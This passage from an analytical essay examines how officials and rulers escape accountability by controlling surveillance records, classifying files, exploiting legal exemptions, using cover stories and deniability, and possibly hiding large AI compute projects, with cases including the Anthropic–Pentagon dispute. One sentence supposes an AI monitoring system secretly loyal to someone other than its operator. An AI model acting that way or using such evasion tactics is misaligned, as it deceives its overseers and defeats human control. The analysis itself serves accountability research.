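| Proxies | Unreliable work, and more people who can talk | Recruitment messages, payments and videos sent as proof | Police who catch the recruits; less often, investigators who trace the recruiter |
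| Finishing before anyone responds | Little rehearsal and no time to correct mistakes | Travel and activity bunched around the event | People who can respond on the spot, and later investigators if the actor is still within reach of the law |

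## When the actor controls the monitoring

A plotter normally cannot change the monitoring he is under, but a ruler or the head of a security agency may be able to decide what the cameras and databases collect, who may search them, how long they keep a record and which records to classify.

The interior minister's phone, the plate readers, his bank card and a fuel station's camera all recorded the evening drive that ruined his alibi. The table shows what he might do about such records if he controlled the police and the camera network.

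| Decision | What the minister could order | What could still expose him |
|---|---|---|
| What to collect | Plate readers ignore official cars, for ministers' safety | The fuel station's own camera and the bank's record of the payment |
| Who may search | Searches on ministers need approval from his private office | The officer who asked and got no answer |
| How long to keep it | Police delete plate records after 30 days | Copies that somebody made in the first month |
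| What to classify | The training estate becomes a secret military site | Anyone with clearance to read the file |

Each order has a respectable justification, since ministers need protection and privacy campaigners also want short retention periods. But if suspicion is equally likely to arise on any day in the year after the drive, a 30-day limit means that only about one investigation in twelve will start in time to use the plate record. The minister also doesn't have to forge records, which may contradict genuine ones in a way that missing records can't.

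### Exemptions in law

Legislatures often grant exemptions openly. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force uses the same software to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to that use. Human rights law and national law still apply to excluded systems, but a security service covered by the exclusion doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems.

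Privacy International, a London campaign group, describes a similar pattern in Britain in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026). The report concludes that the intelligence agencies appear to use AI to gather and interpret vast amounts of public and private data, and can probably use it to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. Even when the government regulates AI, it exempts the agencies from many of the rules.

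The group pieced this together from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements, so its account of what the tools do is partly guesswork. British agencies still need warrants to use their most intrusive powers. But a specialist organisation that has to work out from procurement notices which tools an agency owns has little hope of checking how the agency uses them.

The UK intelligence agencies GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 wanted looser safeguards on bulk personal datasets so that they could train AI models on them, according to a Guardian report cited in Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI*. In its 2025 *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, Privacy International complained that the government had missed opportunities for nearly a decade to create a legal basis for AI tools while continuing to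 deploy them. Statewatch and other European campaign groups objected that year to a British data bill that would give government and police broad exemptions from data protection principles.

An exemption removes the duty to produce the audits and logs that an investigator would later want. It doesn't conceal anything by itself, but it can mean that evidence of misuse is never created.

### Classification

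Classification limits who can read the records that do exist. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'*, argues that secrecy undermines the usual remedies for AI's mistakes, because people who don't know that an agency has analysed their data can't challenge the result. The agency's own staff may also find it hard to challenge, since even a system's developers often can't follow how it reached an answer.

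American rules forbid classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who apply the rules may themselves have something to conceal. In July 2019 President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Trump's political rival Joe Biden. White House staff moved the record of the call to a computer system for especially sensitive secrets. An intelligence officer heard about the call from colleagues and filed a formal complaint, which led to the record's public release within two months of the call. Moving the file limited who could open it, but several officials had listened to the call and could still talk about it.

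### Conversations outside the record

A ruler can also keep a conversation out of the official archive. In March 2025 senior American officials, including the vice president and the defence secretary, used a group chat on the commercial messaging app Signal to discuss imminent air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The national security adviser, Mike Waltz, had set some of the messages to delete automatically. The public learned of the chat because Waltz had mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to it.

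The United States carried out the strikes openly, and the participants may have used Signal for convenience. Still, some of the most powerful people in the country held a consequential discussion that might never have entered the government's archive.

The method has an obvious weakness because every participant has a copy of the messages until they disappear. Any of them could have photographed the screen, and a foreign intelligence service that had broken into one phone could have read the whole chat.

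### Seeing who is investigating

The administrators of a monitoring system can usually see who has searched it and what they searched for. Auditors want these logs because they deter abuse, such as a policeman looking up his former wife. But a minister who can read the log will also see that an inspector has been searching for his cousin's trading company, perhaps weeks before she knows enough to act. The inspector could disguise her interest by searching for fifty other companies at the same time.

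In 2019 the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, put the national intelligence service under his own office. The next year the service tapped the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist. It ended the tap on the day Koukakis asked the communications privacy authority whether his phone was tapped. In 2021 parliament barred the authority from telling people about taps made on national security grounds.

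The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the service learned of his inquiry. The service also tapped Nikos Androulakis while he was running for the leadership of an opposition party. When this became public in 2022, Mitsotakis said that the tap had been lawful but wrong and that he had not known about it. The head of the service resigned.

### Pressure on suppliers

Governments buy much of their AI from companies, which can attach conditions to its use. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept the same terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic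 agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He also thought AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

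The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon objected to a private company limiting military decisions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

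Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, accused it of demanding a role in approving operations. He later said the company had wanted the Pentagon to call it for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two restrictions. He also complained that Anthropic had used the talks for publicity and had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

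Parnell and Amodei were partly talking about different things, since Parnell ruled out illegal surveillance and Amodei was worried about legal surveillance. If an agency may lawfully buy everyone's location records and have an AI system search them, a promise to obey the law doesn't prevent that. Critics see a similar gap in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that its restrictions cover "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information but not collection of their public information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was comfortable with the wording and that Anthropic may have wanted more operational control.

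The Pentagon's position is partly persuasive. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and few people would want a supplier to decide mid-battle which orders its product will follow. But its demand for "all lawful uses" leaves the government to interpret what is lawful, often in secret.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In August a California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then the government had abandoned its claim that the company could tamper with a model after delivering it.

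In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits on use is not the kind of danger the statute was written to address.

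The courts applied different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

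In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts may be a weaker check in wartime. At an earlier stage, the same court emphasised that it would not lightly override the Pentagon's national security judgements during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

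The undisputed facts in the California case say more about secrecy than either ruling does. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term. The company could not enforce it technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The military version gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an official had used Claude to follow a political rival, the company would have had no direct way to find out. (Nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone did.)

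A supplier controls how it trains a model, and a refusal trained into the model still works on a computer the supplier can't see. But the appeals court treated this influence as part of the risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier partly because its model might refuse, and then buy from a competitor.

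Anthropic's refusal made the dispute public. Newspapers and two courts examined what the government might do with AI and purchased data, which probably would not have happened if the company had quietly agreed. A ruler with something to hide therefore has reason to choose a compliant supplier before asking for anything unusual.

### Watching rivals and officers

Autocrats have good reason to monitor their own colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders had removed, in coups, about two thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Senior officers and officials are also easier to monitor usefully than the whole population, because there are few of them and a larger share are probably plotting.

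Surveillance can prevent a coup without identifying a plotter, because officers who might be recorded can't easily find out whether others would join. Sania and colleagues cite research on autocracies where surveillance and intimidation work partly by shaping what people expect to be punished for. A ruler can also keep a general obedient by using what surveillance reveals about his debts or affairs.

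An agency able to watch every officer could also organise a coup. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), a study of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, Sheena Greitens found that autocrats who mainly feared coups divided their security forces into competing agencies, which made the forces worse at gathering intelligence and more violent towards the population.

A ruler who divides monitoring between agencies can miss plots that cross the division. Suppose two agencies each monitor a different half of 5,000 office-holders and share no information. In about half of all possible pairs of plotters, each agency would be watching only one of the two. A single AI system covering everyone would close this gap, but whoever ran it would have the power that the ruler had divided the agencies to avoid creating.

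It is unclear whether AI surveillance makes coups less frequent. Coups are rare, and rulers who already feel threatened may buy the most equipment, so a simple comparison could make surveillance look useless or even harmful when it helps.

### Depending on those who run the system

In late 1979, two officials responsible for monitoring threats to South Korea's dictatorship turned against its leaders within weeks of each other. In October, Kim Jae-gyu, the head of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a private dinner. General Chun Doo-hwan, whose command was responsible for detecting disloyalty in the army, took charge of the investigation. In December he had the army's chief of staff arrested over the killing and seized control of the armed forces.

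AI monitoring could let a ruler depend on fewer people, but he would have to trust each of them with more. A traditional secret police force had thousands of informers and analysts, most of whom knew only a small part of what it had collected. The few administrators of an AI system might be able to search everything it had collected. They could also add the ruler's phone to the list of targets, remove the phone of one of their friends, or alter the reports he receives. He would struggle to notice because he relies on the same system to identify disloyal people. If the AI itself were secretly loyal to someone else, he would face the same danger even if every administrator were loyal to him.

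The actor could appoint a second team to check the first, as autocrats have long done. But the second team would need nearly the same access, so he would have to worry about both.

### What a ruler can't control

Foreign intelligence services don't follow a ruler's data retention rules or need his permission to search. They probably monitor heads of government better than anyone else, because those are the people they most want to watch. Israel reportedly used Tehran's own traffic cameras against Iran's supreme leader. But a foreign service that discovers a ruler's plot may keep quiet to protect its source, or use the secret to blackmail him, so his own citizens may never hear of it.

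Commercial data is harder for a president to suppress than police records, though governments benefit from it too. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle says that any "contractor in Virginia" can now buy capabilities once associated with spy agencies. Jason Koebler of 404 Media adds that the US government uses such contractors to get around warrant requirements. Newspapers and foreign intelligence services can buy some of the same data. It is likely to reveal more about a president's circle than about him, because he may not carry an ordinary phone but his guards, drivers and donors do. He could try to ban the sale of officials' data while still allowing the sale of everyone else's.

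Keeping databases under separate control works well against a minister, who may run the police but not the tax office or the central bank. It works less well against a head of government who can appoint the heads of all three or order them to merge their records. Separation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for the evidence, which may survive in a tax office whose staff have no duty to search for it. Sania and colleagues found that central systems under executive control often escape formal oversight, but that fragmented ones also weaken accountability by spreading responsibility among many bodies.

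Every head of government needs insiders, who can reveal a purpose that records of cars and payments seldom show. Monitoring weakens this check on him by making insiders easier to frighten. Suppose twenty officials know about a plot and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. If the head of government can see who has been calling journalists, and this cuts each official's chance to 1 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 18 per cent.

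The press gets most of its material from these other sources, along with an occasional accident such as Goldberg's invitation. It can embarrass a head of government where courts protect reporters and he doesn't control the broadcasters. Elsewhere, an editor abroad may be the only one who can publish the story, and the ruler can still try to stop his citizens from reading it.

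## Deniability, and exposure without consequences

Even after an editor abroad publishes the story, the ruler can deny it, and readers who believe it may do nothing. So if secrecy fails, the minister with the secret militia may do nearly as well by persuading people that somebody else was responsible, that the evidence is false, or that the matter isn't worth their trouble.

### Shielding the state and shielding the leader

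In 1948 the US National Security Council required planners to design covert operations so that the government could plausibly deny responsibility if they were discovered. Deniability has since come to mean either that a state can deny to foreigners that it acted at all, or that a leader can deny to his own legislature, courts and voters that he knew what his subordinates were doing.

Many people can expose a state's role in an operation, including rival intelligence services, journalists and captured agents, but usually only the few who dealt with the leader can expose his. Hiding the state's role is also easier to reconcile with democracy, because an elected committee can approve an operation and help to hide it from foreigners. A leader who hides his own role is evading the people entitled to hold him responsible.

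The Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s involved the second kind. American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan about the payments so that he could deny knowing about them.

*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) describes how American presidents' deniability faded once the law required them to report covert actions to Congress. A president who has signed such a report can hardly claim that his staff acted without him, though Iran–Contra happened after this reform.

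AI monitoring will probably weaken a state's deniability more than a leader's. Phone and travel records can connect an officer to his service, but they seldom show what the minister in charge knew or wanted. If the minister only hints that the opposition's offices are a nuisance, and a loyal subordinate has them burned down, there may be no order to find.

### Denials that nobody believes

Cormac and Aldrich think plausible deniability was always rarer than governments claimed. The CIA supported "secret" armies of as many as 40,000 people during the Cold War. American newspapers reported on the training of Cuban exiles before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Cormac and Aldrich call such operations implausibly deniable, because the sponsor's role is apparent but unacknowledged.

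British officials made a similar distinction in 1964. An operation was untraceable if nobody could prove British involvement, even if they suspected it. A deniable operation might leave arguable evidence, but it would still be politically possible for ministers to deny British involvement in parliament or at the United Nations.

Governments can benefit from a denial that few people believe. It can convey a threat, as when Israel bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 and wanted Iran to take note. It can also help both sides avoid a larger war. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich say the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse a crisis. Finally, it can slow the response of an alliance such as NATO, whose members have to agree on what happened before they act.

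Sometimes a government wants credit for more than it has done. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that British intelligence was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have taken pressure off the Soviet Union. Britain was hinting at more covert activity than it was carrying out.

Exposure without consequences may not be the normal case. Cormac and Aldrich accept that some plausibly deniable operations have never come to light, so the known ones make deniability look weaker than it is. A statistical study also found that American leaders avoided covert action in countries with dense communications, which suggests that they feared exposure. But Cormac and Aldrich argue that people who predict the end of covert action exaggerate how much past operations relied on deniability. Both views could be right if the risk of exposure deters some operations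 and leaders go ahead with others anyway.

Signals can also fail to reach their target. British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s, but communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids didn't deter it as intended. Rumours can grow beyond the sponsor's control. During the insurgency in Iraq, many people believed that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment. Cormac and Aldrich warn that such suspicion may increase tension and the risk of conflict over time.

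Another difficulty is that most of their examples concern foreign governments, which may pretend to believe a denial because the alternative is war. A prosecutor or an opposition party has no comparable reason to pretend. The minister might still benefit at home if everyone guesses that he sent the militia. His opponents would be more frightened, and he would be safe as long as no court could prove it.

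### How a cover story works

People can also suspect a government without any direct evidence. In 1950 Bulgaria foiled a coup and expelled the American ambassador, whose involvement it had inferred from American policy and his many contacts in Bulgarian politics. Historians have apparently found no evidence that the United States took part. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) uses the case to show that a planner needs to hide the evidence and, if the operation succeeds, to have an innocent explanation for its success.

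They analyse the problem as a game between a leader and an audience, which could be voters, a legislature or foreign allies. The leader may be scrupulous, and never use covert action, or unscrupulous, and use it when it is worth the risk. The audience can't tell which, but starts out thinking that she is probably scrupulous. The game then runs in four steps:

1. The leader learns privately whether a public measure, such as sanctions, would work, and how costly covert action would be.
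2. She takes the public measure, the covert action, both or neither.
3. The policy succeeds or fails. It can succeed by luck even if she did nothing. If she acted covertly, evidence of it comes out with a fixed probability, which Joseph and Malis call transparency.
4. The audience sees the public measure, the result and any evidence that has come out. It then rewards the leader if it thinks she is more likely than not to be scrupulous, and otherwise punishes her.

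When transparency is high, the leader doesn't use covert action, because she would probably get caught. The audience knows this, so it attributes an unexplained success to luck. When transparency is intermediate, she sometimes takes the risk. As transparency falls, the audience becomes more suspicious of unexplained successes, and eventually punishes her for them even without evidence of covert action.

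An unscrupulous leader sometimes uses a cover story when transparency is low. She takes a public measure that she expects to fail, alongside a covert action that she expects to work, and hopes the audience will credit the public measure. This draws attention to the issue and makes people more suspicious at first. It helps only if the policy succeeds, since a failure doesn't need explaining. A cover story is more attractive when the covert action is likely to work and the public measure takes few resources.

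The reassuring result for high transparency may not hold when covert action is very effective and requires very few of the leader's resources, because even certain exposure may not deter her. Better monitoring could therefore fail to prevent covert action if AI also greatly reduced the resources that covert action requires.

### Suspicion when no evidence appears

A simpler calculation shows why an audience relaxes when monitoring finds nothing. Suppose people think there is a 30 per cent chance that the minister has done something covert. If he has, evidence comes out with probability λ. If he hasn't, there is nothing to find. When no evidence appears, the chance that he did it is:

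0.3(1 − λ) / (0.3(1 − λ) + 0.7)

When no evidence comes out, suspicion falls only to about 26 per cent if evidence would have come out a fifth of the time, but to about 4 per cent if it would have come out nine times in ten.

Suppose the minister wants to close a hostile newspaper and could send his militia to frighten its advertisers. This would close the paper 80 per cent of the time, and the paper has a 10 per cent chance of closing if he does nothing. As a cover story, he could publicly withdraw government advertising. People think that would close the paper half the time, but he has seen its accounts and knows it wouldn't. The table gives the public's estimate of the chance that he used the militia.

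| What people know | Evidence would come out 20% of the time | Evidence would come out 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence has appeared, and they don't know what happened to the paper | 26% | 4% |
| The paper has closed for no obvious reason, and no evidence has appeared | 73% | 26% |
| The paper has closed after losing government advertising, and no evidence has appeared | 38% | 7% |

If people punish the minister only when they think he is more likely than not to be guilty, he needs the cover story in the first column but not in the second. Withdrawing the advertising would help him even if it aroused suspicion. If people started out thinking it 40 per cent likely that he was using the militia, they would still end up at about 49 per cent, which is too low for them to punish him.

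These figures assume that the public knows how likely evidence is to come out, but it may not if the minister controls the cameras. Suppose people believe that the system exposes nine plots in ten, while his own chance of exposure is only one in five. He will then escape detection 80 per cent of the time, and when he does, people will think there is only a 26 per cent chance that he closed the paper. If they knew his real chance of exposure, they would put that figure at 73 per cent. Public trust in the monitoring therefore helps protect anyone who can evade it from suspicion.

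The calculation leaves out much of Joseph and Malis's model, in which the leader's behaviour and the audience's suspicions depend on each other. It also assumes, optimistically, that people reason carefully about probabilities. But whatever the exact numbers, the more people expect a system to find wrongdoing, the more they will take a lack of reports from it as evidence of innocence.

### Guatemala in 1954

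Joseph and Malis's main historical case is the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. In August 1953 President Eisenhower authorised a covert CIA operation that trained and armed 480 Guatemalans and spread propaganda to convince Árbenz's supporters that resistance was hopeless. Árbenz resigned in June 1954.

Planners worried that people might find evidence of American involvement or simply infer it. Frank Wisner, who oversaw the Guatemala operation at the CIA, warned that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material". He thought many Latin Americans would blame the United States for any uprising there, whether or not it was responsible.

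Yet the administration loudly drew attention to the country. In March 1954 it put an anti-communist resolution aimed at Guatemala first on the agenda of a conference of American states. In May a ship arrived with weapons that Árbenz had bought from Czechoslovakia, and Eisenhower denounced the purchase and imposed a naval blockade. (The CIA had been planning to plant a fake cache of Soviet arms and "discover" it, but the real shipment made this unnecessary.)

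The usual explanation is that Washington was pressuring Árbenz in every way it could. Joseph and Malis accept that some of the public measures may have helped, but argue that this doesn't explain the publicity inside the United States. The operation's headquarters was in Florida, where press interest could have exposed it. They also quote an American diplomat's record of a conversation with a Guatemalan political figure. The diplomat described Washington's speeches and conference plans, and wrote that he wanted to give the impression that Washington had no concrete plan to intervene.

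After Árbenz fell, the administration publicised its diplomacy, and some observers accepted the story. In 1956 the historian Taylor reviewed the available reports and interviewed people in the region. He concluded that the United States had played an important part, but had difficulty finding evidence that its representatives had joined the plot. He attributed much of the outcome to international bodies, which had failed to help Árbenz partly because of open American pressure.

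The diplomat's note is good evidence that at least one official used a public policy to hide a covert one. It is harder to show that Eisenhower imposed a blockade for this reason, because denouncing communism was popular at home and his party faced congressional elections that November. Joseph and Malis also chose the case because it fitted the conditions of their model, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't independently test it.

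They provide a broader check with data on 157 countries between 1947 and 1989. In the quarter of cases with the sparsest media, the United States threatened or imposed sanctions in 8 per cent of those where it was intervening covertly and 2 per cent of the others. Where media were densest, the pattern reversed, to 3.5 per cent of cases with covert intervention and 8 per cent of those without. The model predicts that covert and public action can go together when exposure is unlikely but become alternatives when it is likely. But this is a simple comparison, and countries with sparse media differ from the rest in many other ways.

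### Casting doubt on true evidence

If evidence does come out, a guilty person can say it is fake. This claim becomes more believable as fakes become more common. Researchers call the benefit he gets from other people's fakes the liar's dividend.

Suppose again that people think there is a 30 per cent chance that the minister ordered an attack. If he did, there is a one in five chance that a genuine recording of the order reaches the press. Whether he did or not, somebody might forge one, and listeners can't tell a forgery from a genuine recording. If the chance of a forgery is 1 per cent, a recording raises their estimate that he ordered the attack from 30 to about 90 per cent. If it is 20 per cent, the same recording raises their estimate only to about 44 per cent.

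The minister can cast doubt on the recording by persuading people that forgers are active, without showing that this recording is forged. He could pay for a few crude fakes of himself to make that more believable. His claim of forgery is weakest when independent records, such as a phone company's, support the recording, and strongest when the only evidence is a single item from an anonymous source, which is how leaks often begin.

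The calculation describes how a careful listener should respond, not how real voters do. Some voters would believe a recording that sounded convincing however common forgeries were, while others would reject anything that embarrassed their party.

Older methods of creating doubt work without fake recordings. Cormac and Aldrich point out that, despite ample evidence of Russian military involvement in Ukraine after 2014, Western news organisations respectfully reported Moscow's flat denials and picked up commentary from Russian-owned outlets and thousands of patriotic bloggers. Reporting both sides can make a well-supported claim look like one of two opinions.

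The KGB thought a forgery could succeed even after being exposed. If American diplomats had to persuade a foreign leader that a document about an American plot was fake, the conversation might remind him of real plots. AI may sometimes detect fakes quickly, but that would not remove this effect.

### Exposure without recognition

Evidence can also be public, undisputed and widely ignored. Stampnitzky (2020), in *Truth and consequences?*, distinguishes exposure, in which information becomes public, from revelation, in which people collectively recognise that they have learned something important. She applies the distinction to the American use of torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

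Stampnitzky found that The New York Times and The Washington Post had published a good deal of evidence that Americans were abusing prisoners before April 2004. Many people remember learning of the abuse that month, when photographs showed American soldiers mistreating prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. After American forces captured a suspected al-Qaeda member, Abu Zubaydah, in 2002, newspapers reported both that interrogators were depriving him of sleep and that officials said they would not torture him. A front-page article in The Washington Post that December had relatively little effect, though it quoted officials who came close to boasting of violating prisoners' rights and of sending prisoners to countries where they would be beaten.

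In March 2003 The New York Times reported that officials had admitted interrogators kept prisoners in painful positions and withheld pain medication from the injured. Other articles debated whether torture could ever be justified, as though it were a question about the future, and the two discussions rarely referred to each other.

Photographs alone don't explain why this changed in 2004, since British authorities had already arrested a soldier in May 2003 over film left at a photo shop that appeared to show the torture of an Iraqi prisoner. Stampnitzky thinks the Abu Ghraib pictures had more effect because they showed soldiers grinning as they humiliated prisoners. This contradicted officials, who had described interrogation as controlled, professional work, and many commentators, who had imagined any torture in the same way.

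Her explanation of this one case is persuasive, but hard to separate from others. The Abu Ghraib photographs were also more numerous and more shocking than earlier evidence, and they appeared on television. By 2004 the war in Iraq was going badly, which may have made people more willing to believe the worst.

Even after the facts were public, the Bush administration argued about what to call them instead of denying them. It distinguished what had happened at Abu Ghraib from its authorised interrogation programme, and released some of the legal memos behind that programme. In 2006 President Bush acknowledged that the CIA had held prisoners in secret prisons, and defended its methods as lawful and necessary.

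AI monitoring could produce many more exposures of this kind. A system might establish that the minister's trading company had paid forty armed men, and he could admit this but say that they were village guards. The argument would then be about whether village guards were justified in burning down offices, which more records of the payments wouldn't resolve.

### The limits of attention

Even an exposure that people understand has to compete with others. Suppose a country's newspapers and parliamentary committees can pursue 10 scandals a year to the point where somebody resigns or stands trial. If 20 credible cases come to light each year, half have consequences. If AI brings 200 to light and that capacity stays the same, only one in 20 does.

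More exposure could make a powerful person safer if a smaller share of exposed cases led to punishment. For example, if his misdeeds have a 20 per cent chance of coming to light and half of exposed cases are punished, his risk of punishment is 10 per cent. If the chance of exposure rises to 90 per cent but only one exposed case in twenty is punished, his risk falls to 4.5 per cent.

The example assumes that cases get attention at random, but an attempted coup would come before a padded expense claim. AI could also help investigators work through more cases. It would help less with the later stages, since a parliament has limited sitting days and voters choose between a few candidates who may all have been exposed for something. The effect is therefore most likely to protect medium-sized abuses that look much alike.

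A government can deliberately add to the competition. Cormac and Aldrich cite two national security lawyers, Michael Reisman and James Baker, who argue that officials can compensate for imperfect secrecy by surrounding an operation with rumours of other plots. At home, the minister could have friendly newspapers accuse a different opposition politician every week, and a true report about his militia would appear among those accusations.

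### What the public will forgive

Opinion polls suggest that Americans dislike covert action. In a 2012 poll about stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, more respondents favoured military action than covert action. But people may object to a covert operation because of its secrecy, its methods or its chances of success, and it is hard to separate these reasons in a poll.

In *Why So Secretive?*, the political scientist Rachel Myrick separated them with three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about imaginary foreign crises, such as a dictator who tortured his people while rebels tried to overthrow him. In that scenario, the US government helped the rebels and either told the American public or kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated their approval on a seven-point scale before and after learning whether the operation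 had succeeded.

| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Military force, or money and weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Military force, sometimes against strong public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy that brought no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Secrecy lowered approval in every experiment, but success raised it by 2.5 to 6.5 times as much. People objected most when military experts had agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. Myrick also expected secrecy to reduce approval more when most of the public opposed the intervention or when it involved American troops, but found no good evidence of either.

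Asking people twice might have drawn too much attention to the outcome, so Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people, who gave a single rating after reading everything. Secrecy affected their ratings even less than it had in the first experiment.

These results suggest that a leader who expects to succeed has little to fear from later exposure, at least for operations abroad. They are weaker evidence about covert action at home, because respondents read that no Americans had died in the operation and that its target was a foreign dictator or a civil war that threatened to spread. The minister's militia would be acting against his own country's voters, many of whom would count its success as a harm. A court can also convict a leader who has high approval in surveys.

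A leader may not always need a covert action to succeed in order to keep public support. President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed. Cormac and Aldrich attribute the rise to his looking decisive, and people may also have rallied to him, as they often do to a president in a crisis.

Party loyalty could protect a leader further. Myrick cites experiments by Christenson and Kriner (2017) in which Americans' views of presidents acting without Congress depended much more on party and policy than on constitutional principle. She therefore expects voters to criticise secrecy by the other party's president but excuse it by their own, though her experiments didn't test this. If she is right, a minister whose supporters make up a secure majority could survive exposure even if everybody believed it.

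### Too late to reverse

Even when people believe an exposure, understand it and object to what it reveals, it can come after the operation has achieved its purpose. Cormac and Aldrich think this is one of the main attractions of ambiguity, because the damage is done by the time the target can investigate or retaliate. In Britain, parliament's intelligence committee announced an inquiry into Russian activity only in November 2017. The Obama administration knew of Russian interference before the 2016 presidential election, but felt unable to respond because of political considerations and competing stories.

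A sponsor may admit his role once denial has served its purpose. President Putin first denied Russian involvement in Ukraine and later acknowledged it, though he still distinguished between regular soldiers and covert operatives. By then an admission did him less harm, and he could present the result as an achievement.

Late exposure matters more when other people can still undo what was done. A court can recover stolen money or cancel a contract years afterwards. If the minister's role in closing the newspaper comes out a year later, he may lose his job. But the reporters will have found other work, the advertisers will still remember the militia, and the election the paper was supposed to cover may be over.

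## Whether a large AI project can be hidden

A small group with a very capable AI system might no longer need the soldiers and officials who could refuse to help. If powerful people can hide the project that builds such a system, many of the other checks on them matter less.

A government could build a secret data centre, or the head of an AI company could use a well-known one for a purpose that outsiders don't suspect. Secret work in a known data centre has no large physical footprint of its own, so a search that would find a secret building may fail to detect such work.

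### The footprint of a secret data centre

Leading AI models need large clusters of chips, which take up space and give off heat, while an algorithm can be copied in seconds. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a reason to monitor computing power, which is easier to watch than data or code.

The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, which xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it had 200,000 chips costing $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of electricity, as much as 250,000 households. At the same cost and power per chip, a secret project with 20,000 chips would need about $700 million of hardware and 30 megawatts.

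A company would struggle to hide a 30-megawatt supply from the local utility, but a government could generate its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation on this scale may be possible. Generating power off-site doesn't necessarily hide it. xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, and researchers still connected them to the site, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

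Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building through cooling equipment that is usually outdoors. Construction is also hard to hide. Large AI data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

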